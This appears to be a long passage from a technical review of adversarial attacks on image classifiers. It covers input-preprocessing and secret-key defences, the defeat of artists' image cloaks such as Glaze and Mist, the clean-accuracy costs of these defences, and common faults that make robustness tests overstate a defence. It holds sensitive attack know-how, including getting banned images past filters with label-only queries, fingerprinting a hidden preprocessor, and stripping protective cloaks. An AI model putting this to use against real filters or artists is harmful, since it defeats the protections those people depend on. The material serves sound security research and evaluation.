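Most of the adaptive attacks described so far assume that the attacker has a copy of the whole system, but someone trying to get a banned picture past a website's filter usually doesn't have one. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) points out that most real systems reveal neither gradients nor class probabilities, so an attacker may see only the final label. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti and colleagues (2023) note that every image a filter catches may lead to throttling or a suspended account, and that existing attacks submit many such images.

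When attackers have limited knowledge, a preprocessor unfamiliar to them could give real protection, because a perturbation made for one pipeline often fails on another. Even researchers who doubt that preprocessing stops informed attackers accept part of this argument. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) cites two studies in which slight random noise on the input impeded every existing attack that relies only on the model's output labels.

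### Transfer attacks

In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial images on a substitute network and submits them to the target. *Back in Black* (Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues, 2021) describes the original version. The attacker sends the target some of the images it was trained on, trains a substitute on the labels it returns, and runs a white-box attack on the substitute.

Preprocessing and retraining can both weaken transferred perturbations. This may partly explain the high scores that Guo et al. and Gowda and Yuan reported against attackers unaware of their defences.

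Such scores depend heavily on which substitutes the attacker tries. Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, using a preprocessor called LINAC. For each image, LINAC trains a tiny neural network to predict a pixel's colour from its position, then gives the classifier the values inside that network instead of the colours. A secret number determines the network's starting weights. The attacker knew everything else, including the classifier's weights.

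The table gives LINAC's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Without an attack it was 93.1%.

| Networks used to make the perturbations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 81.9% |
| Ten LINAC networks with secret numbers chosen by the attacker | 75.6% |
| Ten networks trained on a simplified version of LINAC | 51.2% |
| One network adversarially trained for ℓ2 perturbations | 39.2% |
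| All 23 networks, including a second adversarially trained one | 37.0% |

A test with one ordinary substitute network would have overstated the accuracy by at least 45 percentage points. However, in the last row, an image counts as correct only if it is still classified correctly after every perturbation from every network. An attacker would have to submit dozens of versions of each image to do equally well, which a filter that suspends accounts might prevent.

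### Query attacks

In a query attack, the attacker sends altered images to the target model and uses its outputs to improve the perturbation. If the outputs include class probabilities, the attacker can use Square Attack, which changes the colour of a randomly placed square and keeps the change if it reduces the correct label's lead over the next most likely label. Square Attack needs no gradient, so a rounding step doesn't stall it as it stalls PGD. Rusu and colleagues also tested JPEG compression on CIFAR-10. At the stronger of their two settings, accuracy was 27.5% under PGD with an approximate backward pass and 6.3% under Square Attack.

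Preprocessing is a bigger obstacle to attacks that use only the final label. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts with a heavily altered image that the target already misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. Several later attacks estimate the best direction by submitting many slightly different images and noting which labels change. If the preprocessor turns several of these images into the same output, the extra queries provide no new information.

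In the main example from Sitawarin and colleagues, adding one preprocessor to an ImageNet classifier raised the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation from 3.7 to 28.5. The table shows results for HopSkipJump, a label-only attack that needed an average perturbation of 3.6 without preprocessing.

| Preprocessor | Attacker ignores it | Attacker accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| Crop from 256 × 256 to 224 × 224 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
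| Resize from 1024 × 1024 to 224 × 224, nearest pixel | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Same resize, averaging nearby pixels (bilinear) | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Neural-network denoiser | 24.4 | 10.5 |
| Neural-network compression | 25.1 | 15.8 |

Geometry explains most of the nearest-pixel result. Nearest-pixel resizing keeps only about one pixel in 21, but an attacker who doesn't know this changes them all. A perturbation spread evenly over the photograph has 1024/224, or about 4.6, times the L2 norm of one confined to the pixels that are kept, which is close to the measured ratio of 4.5.

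The extra length comes from altering more colour values. The uninformed attacker alters 21 times as many, but in both cases the altered values move by about 2.4 levels on average. These changes are far less conspicuous than proponents of preprocessing hope for.

For cropping or resizing, the attacker runs the ordinary attack on the small image that the classifier receives, then calculates the smallest change to the full photograph that would produce the altered small image. For rounding and compression, the attacker passes each image through the preprocessor before submitting it, which steers the search towards changes that survive preprocessing.

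Sitawarin and colleagues say that their attacks are as effective as attacking the classifier alone. The table supports this for cropping, nearest-pixel resizing, rounding and JPEG, but not for neural compression, where the informed attacker still needed a perturbation over four times the original size. That gap may come from a weak attack, because the method for compression works best when running the preprocessor twice gives the same result as running it once, and neural compression doesn't have this property. Chains of preprocessors also kept some of their effect. With resizing, cropping and JPEG together, forcing a chosen wrong label took a distance of 283 when the attack was designed without the preprocessors in mind and 154 when it was designed with them in mind, against 19 with no preprocessing.

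The attacker also has to discover which preprocessor the system uses. Sitawarin and colleagues guess a preprocessor and test the guess. They find two images that differ by one level at one pixel but get different labels, so almost any further change that reaches the classifier is likely to alter at least one label. They then change both images in a way that the guessed preprocessor would erase. If neither label changes over repeated trials, the guess is probably right.

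Identifying the preprocessor of publicly hosted models took an average of 49 queries for common resizing settings, 52 for cropping, 70 for JPEG and 632 for an arbitrary resize. The attacker needs to do this only once per system, whereas the attack itself kept improving for about 10,000 queries per image in the longest runs. Extra queries never let an attack that did not know the preprocessor catch up. Identification works only if the true preprocessor is on the attacker's list of guesses.

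*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* reaches a similar result for defences designed to protect the resizing step. Most were ineffective against a query attack that accounted for both the resizing and the classifier.

A reversible colour conversion shouldn't slow a query attack by wasting queries because, apart from rounding, it never maps two different images to the same output. The attacker therefore doesn't need to identify the conversion. A network trained on YUV images might still resist perturbations transferred from an RGB network if the two had learned sufficiently different decision boundaries.

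### Transformations with a secret key

A defender can also try to make the pipeline impossible to guess. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, scramble every image with a secret key before training and classification. They divide the image into small blocks and apply the same scrambling to each block, in one of three ways:

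- pixel shuffling puts the block's colour values in a different order;
- bit flipping replaces half of the values, v, with 255 − v;
- FFX encryption replaces half of the values using an encrypted lookup table.

A 4 × 4 colour block has 48 values, which pixel shuffling can arrange in about 10⁶¹ ways.

Pixel shuffling, like conversion to YUV, is linear and reversible. It also preserves the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 size of every perturbation, because it only moves values around. Anyone with the key can compute exact gradients through it, so it offers little protection beyond the secrecy of the key. A secret colour matrix would be a weaker version of the same defence, because an attacker would have only nine numbers to find.

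Attackers without the key did badly in the first tests. On CIFAR-10, a network with pixel shuffling in 4 × 4 blocks had 91.8% clean accuracy, and PGD with a key chosen by the attacker succeeded on 3.3% of images. Averaging gradients over 30 keys succeeded on 1.7%, and transferring perturbations from a substitute trained with another key succeeded on 5.1%. The bit-flipping version was vulnerable to an attacker with the network's weights, who can start from a random key, swap pairs of entries and keep the swaps that improve accuracy. This attack succeeded on 77.8% of images against bit flipping, but only 3.7% against pixel shuffling.

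AprilPyone and Kiya assume that attackers don't have the key and never see the model's output under the correct key. In their query tests, the attacker submitted images scrambled with a wrong key, so the answers were a poor guide to the real system. But they also propose that a provider could hold the key, for example in a self-driving car. Anyone who could submit images to such a system and see its answers would be seeing output under the correct key.

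They tested this situation a month later in *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020). The table gives attack success rates for pixel shuffling with the same block size and perturbation budget. SPSA and NATTACK use the model's scores on many nearby images to search for a perturbation.

| Query attack | Answers under a wrong key | Answers under the correct key |
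|---|---|---|
| SPSA | 3.0% | 99.7% |
| NATTACK | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| Square Attack | not tested | 98.9% |

The same three attacks succeeded on 99% to 100% of images against an undefended network, so the key gave essentially no protection against them.

As a remedy, AprilPyone and Kiya proposed nine networks with different keys that vote on the label. Users see the probabilities from only one of them, the "front-end" network. The three attacks then succeeded on 8.9%, 1.7% and 0.8% of images. An attacker who relies on those probabilities optimises against one network and hopes that the perturbation transfers to the others. When all nine networks used the same small block size, which presumably made them more alike, SPSA succeeded on 58.3%. A label-only attack on the final vote would be a more direct test.

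An attacker who can't query the system but has the network's weights and training data can get round the key too. Rusu and colleagues keep the classifier's weights fixed and train a new first stage, h, to replace the secret transformation:

minimise over h the average of L(f(h(x)), y)

Once f(h(x)) classifies ordinary images correctly, the attacker runs PGD on it and submits the resulting images to the real system. This reduced the accuracy of a pixel-shuffling network from 97.0% to 0%. AprilPyone and Kiya had argued that nobody could extract the key from the model or the training data. The attack finds a substitute good enough for making adversarial images without recovering the key.

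The same method left LINAC with 35.3% accuracy, slightly less than the combined attacks from all 23 transfer networks did. Rusu and colleagues do not claim that LINAC is robust. In their threat model, the attacker cannot query the system under the correct key, so the 35.3% doesn't apply to an attacker who can.

Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024), in *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense*, combine keys with randomness. A single keyed network kept 93.8% accuracy under a gradient attack made without the key, but only 0.4% under Square Attack. Averaging four keyed networks raised accuracy under Square Attack to only 1.5%. When the system instead averaged three or four of the networks, chosen at random for each query, that accuracy rose to 76.5%.

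Nearly all of this gain comes from the random choice, which makes it hard for an attacker using Square Attack to tell whether a small change helped. With four networks there are only five possible combinations, so an attacker could send each image several times and average the answers. The standard attacks that Iijima and colleagues used don't do this. Iijima and colleagues also compare their results with the leading entries on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, but no key was hidden from the attackers in those tests.

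Other researchers still rely on secrets. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that encrypting a file's bytes before classification greatly reduces transfer attacks, but explicitly doesn't claim to stop all of them. The adaptive attacker in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) knows the whole detector except a secret string of bits, so has to plan for many possible strings. Neither result would apply to an attacker who obtains the secret.

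### Image cloaks

Image cloaks reverse the usual roles, because the perturbation is the defence. An artist adds a small perturbation to a picture before publishing it, so that anyone who trains an image generator on it will get poor imitations of the artist's style. The person training the generator can choose a transformation after seeing the published picture.

The best-known cloaking tool is Glaze, which artists had downloaded more than 740,000 times by June 2023. *Glaze* (2023) acknowledges that the tool is not a permanent solution and that future methods could defeat it.

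Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on the work of ten artists. They trained generators on protected and unprotected pictures, then asked crowdworkers to choose the better imitation from each pair. People would choose the imitation made from protected pictures about 50% of the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

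People preferred the imitation made from Glaze-protected pictures 30% of the time even when the researchers did not try to defeat the cloak. The original Glaze study's results imply a figure of at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attribute the difference to small variations in the training software. With the most effective preprocessing, the median across artists was above 40% for all three tools. The average was similar for historical artists (42.2%) and for living artists whose work was probably rare in the generator's training data (43.5%).

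The preprocessing consisted of ordinary image operations, most of which were available before the cloaking tools came out. The developers of Mist and Glaze had tested similar operations and reported that their cloaks survived them, but small changes to those operations were enough to defeat the cloaks.

The crowdworkers weren't artists and may have missed differences that an artist would notice. Hönig and colleagues reply that ordinary buyers' opinions matter too, because an artist could lose them as customers. Protection also varied considerably between artists, who have no way of checking how well their own work is protected.

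Glaze 2.0 and an updated Mist came out after the user study and did not stop the same methods. Glaze 2.1 targets those methods, but it can't protect copies people have already downloaded. Hönig and colleagues conclude that artists are at an inherent disadvantage because they have to act first.

Later work mostly supports this conclusion. *BridgePure* (2024) reports removing Glaze and Mist cloaks using a limited number of pairs of protected and unprotected versions of the same pictures. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) uses LightShed, a trained system that detects and reconstructs the perturbations added by Glaze and a related tool, Nightshade. *GuardDoor* (2025), which also aims to protect artists, describes perturbation-based cloaks as fragile and proposes building the protection into the generator instead.

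Others are trying to make cloaks that survive transformations. *StyleGuard* (2025) averages over transformations the copier might use, as attackers do against random preprocessors. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports that its cloak outperformed earlier ones under noise, blurring, JPEG compression and resizing. However, the test covered only selected operations, and a copier can look for others.

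### Moving last and keeping secrets

Preprocessing often defeats cloaks but fails as a defence for classifiers, largely because whoever acts second can adapt to the other side's choice. A copier sees the finished perturbation and can try transformations until one works. A classifier's owner usually has to choose the transformation first, so an informed attacker can search for a perturbation that gets past it. The comparison is inexact because spoiling a generator's training is a different task from fooling a finished classifier.

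A random preprocessor chooses its crop or noise after the attacker has submitted the image, but an attacker who knows the range of choices can prepare a perturbation designed to work on average across them. A defender can instead choose a secret key in advance and hide it from the attacker. The key helps only while the attacker has no other way to test perturbations, such as querying the system or training a replacement for the secret step.

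Tests against attackers with limited knowledge can support a claim about a particular kind of access. For example, a preprocessor may make a service harder to attack if the service returns only labels, limits queries and keeps its weights private. To support that claim, the service's owner should test attacks transferred from many substitute models and run query attacks through the same interface that users have, with the correct key in place.

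Tests against attackers with limited knowledge can't show how well a defence would hold up against someone who knows how it works. For example, pixel shuffling looked strong against query attacks until the attacker could see the model's outputs under the correct key.

Attackers' lack of expertise is an even less reliable barrier than their lack of access. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023), Carlini completely broke a defence published at a leading security conference that year. GPT-4 wrote all the attack code, following Carlini's instructions.

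## What the transformations cost in accuracy

Most of the images a classifier receives come from people who aren't attacking it, so any loss of clean accuracy from a defence affects ordinary use. Hendrycks and Gimpel claimed in 2016 that training on YUV images "has no impact on accuracy", but they didn't report their own network's clean accuracy. They argued that the conversion destroys nothing in the image, and cited a master's thesis that had already looked into the question, Perelló Nieto's *Merging chrominance and luminance in early, medium, and late fusion* (2015).

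In the thesis, Perelló Nieto trained the same small convolutional network on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, once in RGB and once in YUV, and checked it on another 10,000. The best accuracy was 80.3% in RGB and 79.7% in YUV, a difference of 60 images. Perelló Nieto thought this too small to be significant and suggested the random starting weights as a likely cause. Ten later runs of the YUV network averaged 80.3%, the same as the RGB result. The RGB network was run only once, so a real difference of half a point in either direction is still possible.

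The citation supports "little or no impact". The argument from reversibility is weaker because it guarantees only that some YUV network matches the RGB one. Training may not find that network. Rewriting the first layer of a trained RGB network produces a match without further training, but the result is vulnerable to the same adversarial images. A more robust YUV network would have to compute a different function, so its clean accuracy would have to be measured.

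### Networks trained in different colourspaces

In *ColorNet*, Gowda and Yuan (2019) trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 in each of ten colourspaces. RGB and YUV tied at 78.89%, and YCbCr and two other close relatives of YUV came within 0.11 points of that, or 11 of the 10,000 test images. HSV was lowest at 78.57%. Only LAB stood out, at 80.43%. LAB is not a linear function of RGB, so an ordinary first layer can't reproduce it, and the gain could be real. But Gowda and Yuan report only one figure per colourspace, and the best result from ten single runs usually overstates the true accuracy a little.

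*ColorNet* says in its abstract that colourspaces "can significantly affect classification accuracy", but later describes these figures as "more or less the same". The differences are larger for individual classes and for combined networks. One class had 82% accuracy in one colourspace and 72% in another, and combining seven networks, each using a different colourspace, raised overall accuracy to 86.14%. Two RGB networks with different starting weights would also disagree about some classes, and averaging several networks usually improves accuracy whatever their inputs. Gowda and Yuan compared the combination with a single RGB network, so it is unclear how much of the seven-point gain comes from using different colourspaces.

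Xian, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Network Image Classification Based on Different Color Spaces*, ran a much broader comparison, with five networks, four datasets and nine colourspaces. They also conclude that the choice of colourspace can significantly affect accuracy, and that some classes are more sensitive to it than others. A network that merged two colourspaces beat the single-colourspace networks on most of the datasets. The abstract doesn't give the size of any of these differences. RGB and YUV could still tie, as in *ColorNet*, even if other colourspaces among the nine differ significantly.

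*Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet* (2016) compared five image encodings and found that RGB gave the highest accuracy, 47.1%, ahead of YCbCr, HSV, LAB and greyscale. It also tested networks that learn their own colour conversion, using extra layers that mix the channels of one pixel at a time. The best of these reached 48.5% and the worst 46.3%. The extra layers add weights as well as changing the colourspace, so the 1.4-point gain may not be due to colour alone.

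For YUV and related colourspaces, the measured drop in accuracy is between zero and about half a percentage point. A larger drop has three possible causes: the transformation may destroy information, it may give a trained network inputs unlike those it learned from, or the training settings may suit RGB better. Retraining deals with unfamiliar inputs and retuning deals with unsuitable settings, but neither restores lost information.

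### What colour is worth

The effect of losing information is easiest to see with greyscale conversion, because several groups have trained networks on grey images from the start. The table compares their results with those of networks trained on colour images and tested on grey ones.

| Task | Trained on grey images? | Accuracy in colour | Points lost in greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | Yes | 80.3% | 3.0 |
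| ImageNet, small network | Yes | 47.1% | 5.2 to 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | No | 93.7% | 7.4 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | No | 78.3% | 10.9 |
| Photographs from a 2017 competition | No | 92.6% | 13.1 |
| Photographs, DINOv2 | No | 94.9% | 0.5 |

The two results for networks trained on grey images come from Perelló Nieto and from *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*. Aydin and colleagues measured the losses of 7.4 and 13.1 points when they considered greyscale as a defence against their chroma attack, and warned that it might do more harm than good. They don't mention retraining. The DINOv2 figure is from the dithering study by Belousov and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the networks differ from row to row, but on CIFAR-10 it suggests that retraining might recover more than half of the 7.4 points.

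How much colour matters also depends on what the classifier must distinguish. *What's color got to do with it?* (2023) reports that deep face-recognition networks are virtually as accurate when trained on grey images as on colour ones. When the researchers limited the first layer to a single filter, the network learned to convert the image to grey. However, *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (2020) found much lower greyscale accuracy on CUB-200, a collection of bird species, than on a collection of cat and dog breeds. Fine-tuning a pretrained network reduced the dependence on colour.

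An average can hide large losses in a few classes. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) reports that when GoogLeNet, a network trained in colour, was given grey ImageNet photographs, its precision fell by 43% for vegetables, 60% for fruits and 67% for prepared dishes. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), which used 16 broad categories, found that removing colour lowered accuracy by 4.81% on average for three networks but by only 1.88% for human observers.

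### Unfamiliar colours

In *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, De and Pedersen (2021) took networks trained on ordinary colour photographs and tested them, without retraining, on 49,101 ImageNet images with altered colours. The table gives the results for a ResNet.

| Change to the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.3% |
| Noise added to Cb and Cr | 76.8% |
| Only 64 colours kept | 76.5% |
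| Channel a of LAB set to zero | 72.0% |
| Channel b of LAB set to zero | 69.8% |
| Saturation in HSV set to zero | 67.4% |
| Cb set to zero | 57.9% |
| Cr set to zero | 39.4% |

Setting saturation to zero removes all the colour and lowers accuracy by 10.9 points, while setting Cr to zero removes only one colour channel but lowers accuracy by 38.9 points. Lost information alone therefore doesn't explain the drop. Zeroing Cr probably does more damage because zero is not a neutral value for that channel. In the usual 8-bit encoding, grey has a Cr of 128, so a Cr of zero turns a mid-grey pixel from (128, 128, 128) into roughly (0, 219, 128), a vivid green. De and Pedersen note that their altered images have yellow and cyan tinges. In LAB, zero normally means no colour difference, and the losses there are much smaller.

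Better-trained networks also lose much less accuracy on the same images. The strongest network De and Pedersen tested, a large EfficientNet trained partly on extra images with noise added, fell only from 86.8% to 78.9% without Cr. Removing Cr discards the same information for both networks, so most of the ResNet's 38.9-point drop must come from how that network responds to strange colours.

This matters for any preprocessor added to an existing classifier, such as Hendrycks and Gimpel's squaring and blurring step. In earlier tests that De and Pedersen review, noise and blur were particularly harmful to networks, so this step probably lowers accuracy.

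### Settings chosen for RGB

Perelló Nieto chose the learning rate and other training settings for an RGB network and used them unchanged for YUV. Because the conversion rescales the first layer's updates, a learning rate that suits RGB may be too low or too high for YUV. The penalty on large weights also changes, because the same function needs different weights in the two encodings. The YUV networks in the thesis fit their training images less closely. Their lowest training error averaged 0.080, compared with 0.057 for the RGB run. The gap didn't appear in accuracy on new images, but it might with a larger network or a shorter training run.

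A sparse autoencoder learns features by compressing and rebuilding small patches of an image. *Unsupervised feature learning with sparse autoencoders in YUV space* (2016) reports that YUV features learned this way did as well as RGB features, or slightly better, provided that the luma channel was properly whitened. A defender who finds that YUV lowers accuracy by a point or two should therefore try several learning rates before blaming the colourspace. A reported gain may likewise only reflect more careful tuning of the YUV network.

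A network designed around luma and chroma can do a little better still. Perelló Nieto gave luma and chroma separate filters in the first layer and merged them in the second, which raised average accuracy over ten runs from 80.3% to 80.9%. But the larger of these networks had about 7% more weights, and according to a note added after the thesis was finished, an ordinary first layer seems able to match it.

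### Losses from lossy and random transformations

Transformations that discard information reduce accuracy more, by an amount that depends heavily on the setting. The networks in this table were all trained on transformed images, so the losses can't be due to unfamiliar inputs.

| Transformation | Test images | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to black or white | MNIST | 99.3% | 98.5% |
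| Rounding each channel to 0 or 1 | CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 80.3% |
| Image quilting | ImageNet | 76% | 69.7% |
| Total variation minimisation | ImageNet | 76% | 66.3% |
| Random cropping | ImageNet | 76% | 65.4% |

The rounding figures are from Ding and colleagues, whose "infinite saturation" amounts to one bit per channel, and the other three are from Guo and colleagues. Rounding to one bit barely affects accuracy on handwritten digits but lowers it by 14.7 points on photographs, which it reduces to eight colours. Milder rounding lowers accuracy much less. Keeping 64 colours lowered the accuracy of De and Pedersen's ResNet by only 1.8 points without retraining, although they picked the colours to fit the images, which does less damage than spacing the levels evenly. They also cite studies in which JPEG compression lowered accuracy. The loss depends on the quality setting, so a figure for JPEG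 means little unless the setting is given.

Pestana and colleagues write that applying many transformations, as random barrages do, has "significant adverse effects" on clean accuracy. Sitawarin and colleagues attacked a rebuilt barrage that had 88.1% clean accuracy on Imagenette. Their own version had 81.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.0% for the ordinary networks of Ding and colleagues. Further training on the transformed images recovers some of the lost accuracy, but Gao and colleagues found that it also removes much of the protection.

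### Compared with adversarial training

Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, from 95.0% to 85.4% on CIFAR-10 in the experiments of Ding and colleagues. It makes training much slower too. If the attack takes ten gradient steps, each batch of images needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one. By contrast, Gowda and Yuan timed their small network at 26 seconds in every colourspace. However, adversarial training adds computation only during training, and the finished network runs at normal speed, whereas total variation minimisation slows down every classification.

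The loss of clean accuracy has to be weighed against the robustness gained. In Ding and colleagues' tests, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 9.6 points and gave 43.2% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. The three adversarially trained networks in Wesego and Rooshenas's more recent comparison kept 65% to 66% accuracy under PGD. The random defence of Sitawarin and colleagues had 81.1% clean accuracy and 29.9% robust accuracy at 8/255. On these figures it was worse on both measures than Ding and colleagues' adversarially trained network, although the networks and attacks weren't identical.

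### When a loss is worth paying

Suppose a service classifies 1,000 ordinary photographs. It gets about 760 right without a defence and about 697 with quilting, a loss of 63. If an attacker who knows about the quilting alters all 1,000, quilting may provide no protection in return for that loss, because the number right can fall to zero with or without it, as Athalye and colleagues showed for the strongest of these defences.

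More generally, let c be the clean accuracy lost, r the accuracy gained on attacked images and p the share of images that someone has attacked. The defence raises overall accuracy only if

p · r > (1 − p) · c, which means p > c / (c + r)

When r is zero, no value of p is large enough for the defence to improve overall accuracy. r can be substantial when attackers have limited knowledge. The quilted network of Guo and colleagues kept about 65% accuracy on perturbations made for their original ResNet-50. If those perturbations would have fooled the original every time, quilting improves overall accuracy once more than about 9% of the images are adversarial. Against an attacker who has the retrained network but not the quilting step, accuracy fell as low as 30.5%, which raises the threshold to about 17%, and few services face attacks on that scale.

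The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but often they aren't. For a filter that blocks banned pictures, letting one through may be a hundred times worse than mislabelling a holiday photograph. With that weighting, the 9% threshold drops to about 0.1%, and losing six points of accuracy could be acceptable, but only while attackers don't know about the quilting. The filter's owner has to judge how long that will last.

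The owner should also test an ordinary classifier, trained from new starting weights and kept private, because part of quilting's 65% may come simply from using a different network. This classifier loses no clean accuracy, so if it resists transferred perturbations nearly as well as the quilted one, there is no reason to give up the 63 photographs.

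## How a test can overstate a defence

Robust accuracy depends on which attacks the evaluators tried, so almost any mistake in an attack makes the defence look better than it is. Mistakes about units and visibility have less predictable effects, and some make a defence look worse than it is.

### Faults that matter for input transformations

Suppose a tester limits changes to ε in YCbCr when the claim is about RGB. In each of the three conversion formulas, the absolute values of the coefficients add up to 1, so changing red, green and blue by at most ε also changes Y, Cb and Cr by at most ε. The YCbCr limit therefore allows every perturbation that the RGB limit allows, plus many others, including changes to blue of up to 2.77ε. This makes the measured robust accuracy too low. It also makes the perturbations look larger than those made for an RGB network, so a defence meant to make attacks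 visible seems more effective than it is.

If the limit on the attacker's changes applies to squared pixel values instead of the original ones, the attacker can change bright pixels less than intended and dark pixels more. Measured robust accuracy will therefore tend to be too high on bright images and too low on dark ones.

Step sizes chosen for RGB cause a different problem. If a label changes after a move of six levels and each step is five levels, an attack designed to find a small perturbation stops at ten. The same step size overshoots further when the attack runs on YCbCr values, which makes the perturbation more visible than necessary. Under a fixed budget, a poor step size makes the measured robust accuracy too high. Five steps of one level can't use up a budget of eight, and steps of 16 levels or more move a value from one limit to the other whenever its gradient changes sign.

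Testing a defence with attacks made for the undefended model also overstates its robustness. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence that rebuilds an image from only its largest cosine-transform coefficients. Its proposers made adversarial MNIST digits for the undefended classifier, passed them through the defence and reported over 75% accuracy with 55 pixels changed. This result was suspicious because changing 25 pixels is enough to make people read a different digit. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the transformation and classifier together, they needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended network.

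An attack with too few steps or starting points also makes a defence look stronger than it is. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested a defence that combines many networks, whose proposers had reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Fixing an unstable calculation in the attack brought this below 20%. Three routine additions then brought it below 5%: aiming at each of the nine wrong labels, starting from five random points for each, and counting any successful image found along the way, not only the last one. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how long each attack took to settle.

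If a test measures how large a perturbation must be to fool the classifier, stopping the attack at its first success overstates robustness, because the first successful perturbation is rarely the smallest. One attack on a speech-recognition defence reduces this problem by cutting the permitted distortion by 10% after each success and searching again. Ten cuts would reduce the limit to about 35% of its starting value. Stopping at the first success is harmless if the perturbation budget is fixed and the classifier always gives the same answer for the same image.

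If a classifier's output varies randomly between runs, an attack's first success may be luck. The image saved at that point may fail to fool the classifier when the tester runs it again, which makes the defence look too strong. Counting every lucky mistake as a successful attack makes it look too weak. Tramèr and colleagues found one classifier that mislabelled even unaltered images on 5% to 10% of runs.

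Choosing example images by hand can bias a claim about how visible attacks are in either direction, but the person choosing usually wants a particular result. Someone who wants to show that a defence makes attacks obvious will tend to pick the images with the strongest tints. Viewers who know which image came from the defended network may also look harder for flaws in it.

### Five signs that an attack has failed

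Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an attack failed because its gradients were misleading. Each compares the attack with something it should easily beat.

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. In a white-box test, the iterative attack should be stronger, so it has probably got stuck at a point where no small step helps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the white-box attack is making poor use of its extra information.
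- An attack with no size limit fails on some images. The attacker could simply replace the picture with one from another class, so the success rate should be 100%.
- Random guessing finds adversarial images that a gradient attack misses. Trying 100,000 or more random perturbations is a very inefficient search, so a working gradient should lead to those images first.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate. The larger budget includes every perturbation allowed by the smaller one, and a significant increase should let the attack fool many more images.

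The defence that combined many networks clearly showed the third sign, with a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. With that budget, an attacker can turn every pixel of every image mid-grey. The classifier then receives the same grey image each time, so its accuracy can't exceed 10% on ten classes of equal size. The defence's proposers cited the graph showing this result as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell quickly as the budget grew.

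Tramèr and colleagues also treat an adaptive attack as suspect if it does little better than one designed without knowledge of the defence, a warning sign that is especially useful for preprocessors. They found this in a defence that blends each image with other randomly chosen images before classifying it. An adversarially trained network with this defence kept 63.4% accuracy against attackers unaware of the defence and about 57% in the proposers' adaptive test, which ran several separate attacks and averaged the finished perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed gradients through the blending at every step, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same network without the blending.

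### Passing all five checks

A defence can show none of the five signs and still score well only because the attack did not work properly. Athalye and colleagues said the list might not cover every case, but later researchers began to treat a clean result as proof. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample called Parametric Noise Injection. This defence adds random noise inside the network, for example to its weights, and learns the strength of the noise during adversarial training.

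They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes with and without the noise, then attacked them with ten PGD steps and five restarts. The table gives percentage accuracy for the defence's default version. The last column gives accuracy when the attack averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise at each step.

| Network and budget | Clean | PGD | PGD with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise, 2/255 | 82.9 | 65.4 | not needed |
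| With noise, 2/255 | 83.2 | 70.3 | 62.7 |
| No noise, 4/255 | 78.1 | 50.9 | not needed |
| With noise, 4/255 | 82.0 | 60.6 | 44.5 |

The noise seems to raise accuracy by five to ten points under ordinary PGD, but lowers it by three to six when the attack uses averaging. Popovic and colleagues tested 16 combinations of noise type, network and budget, and in all of them the noisy network was less accurate under the averaged attack than the network without noise.

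The averaged attack used 25 times as many gradient computations as the attack on the ordinary network, so the ordinary network might also lose a little accuracy under a longer attack. That could shrink the noisy network's deficit but wouldn't restore its apparent gain. Popovic and colleagues have weaker evidence that the defence passed the five checks, because they rely on the original proposers' report and don't describe repeating the checks on their own networks. They recommend adding an averaged attack to the checklist, and accept that even the longer list could miss some cases.

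The five signs also can't reveal a mistake that affects every attack equally. If a tester applies the perturbation budget to saturated or squared images, the same wrong limit applies to one-step, iterative and black-box attacks, so their results will still rank in the expected order.

### Adaptive tests that were too weak

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences given an adaptive test, in which the attacker knows how the defence works, rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below the reported figure, even though most of the defences had already been tested adaptively.

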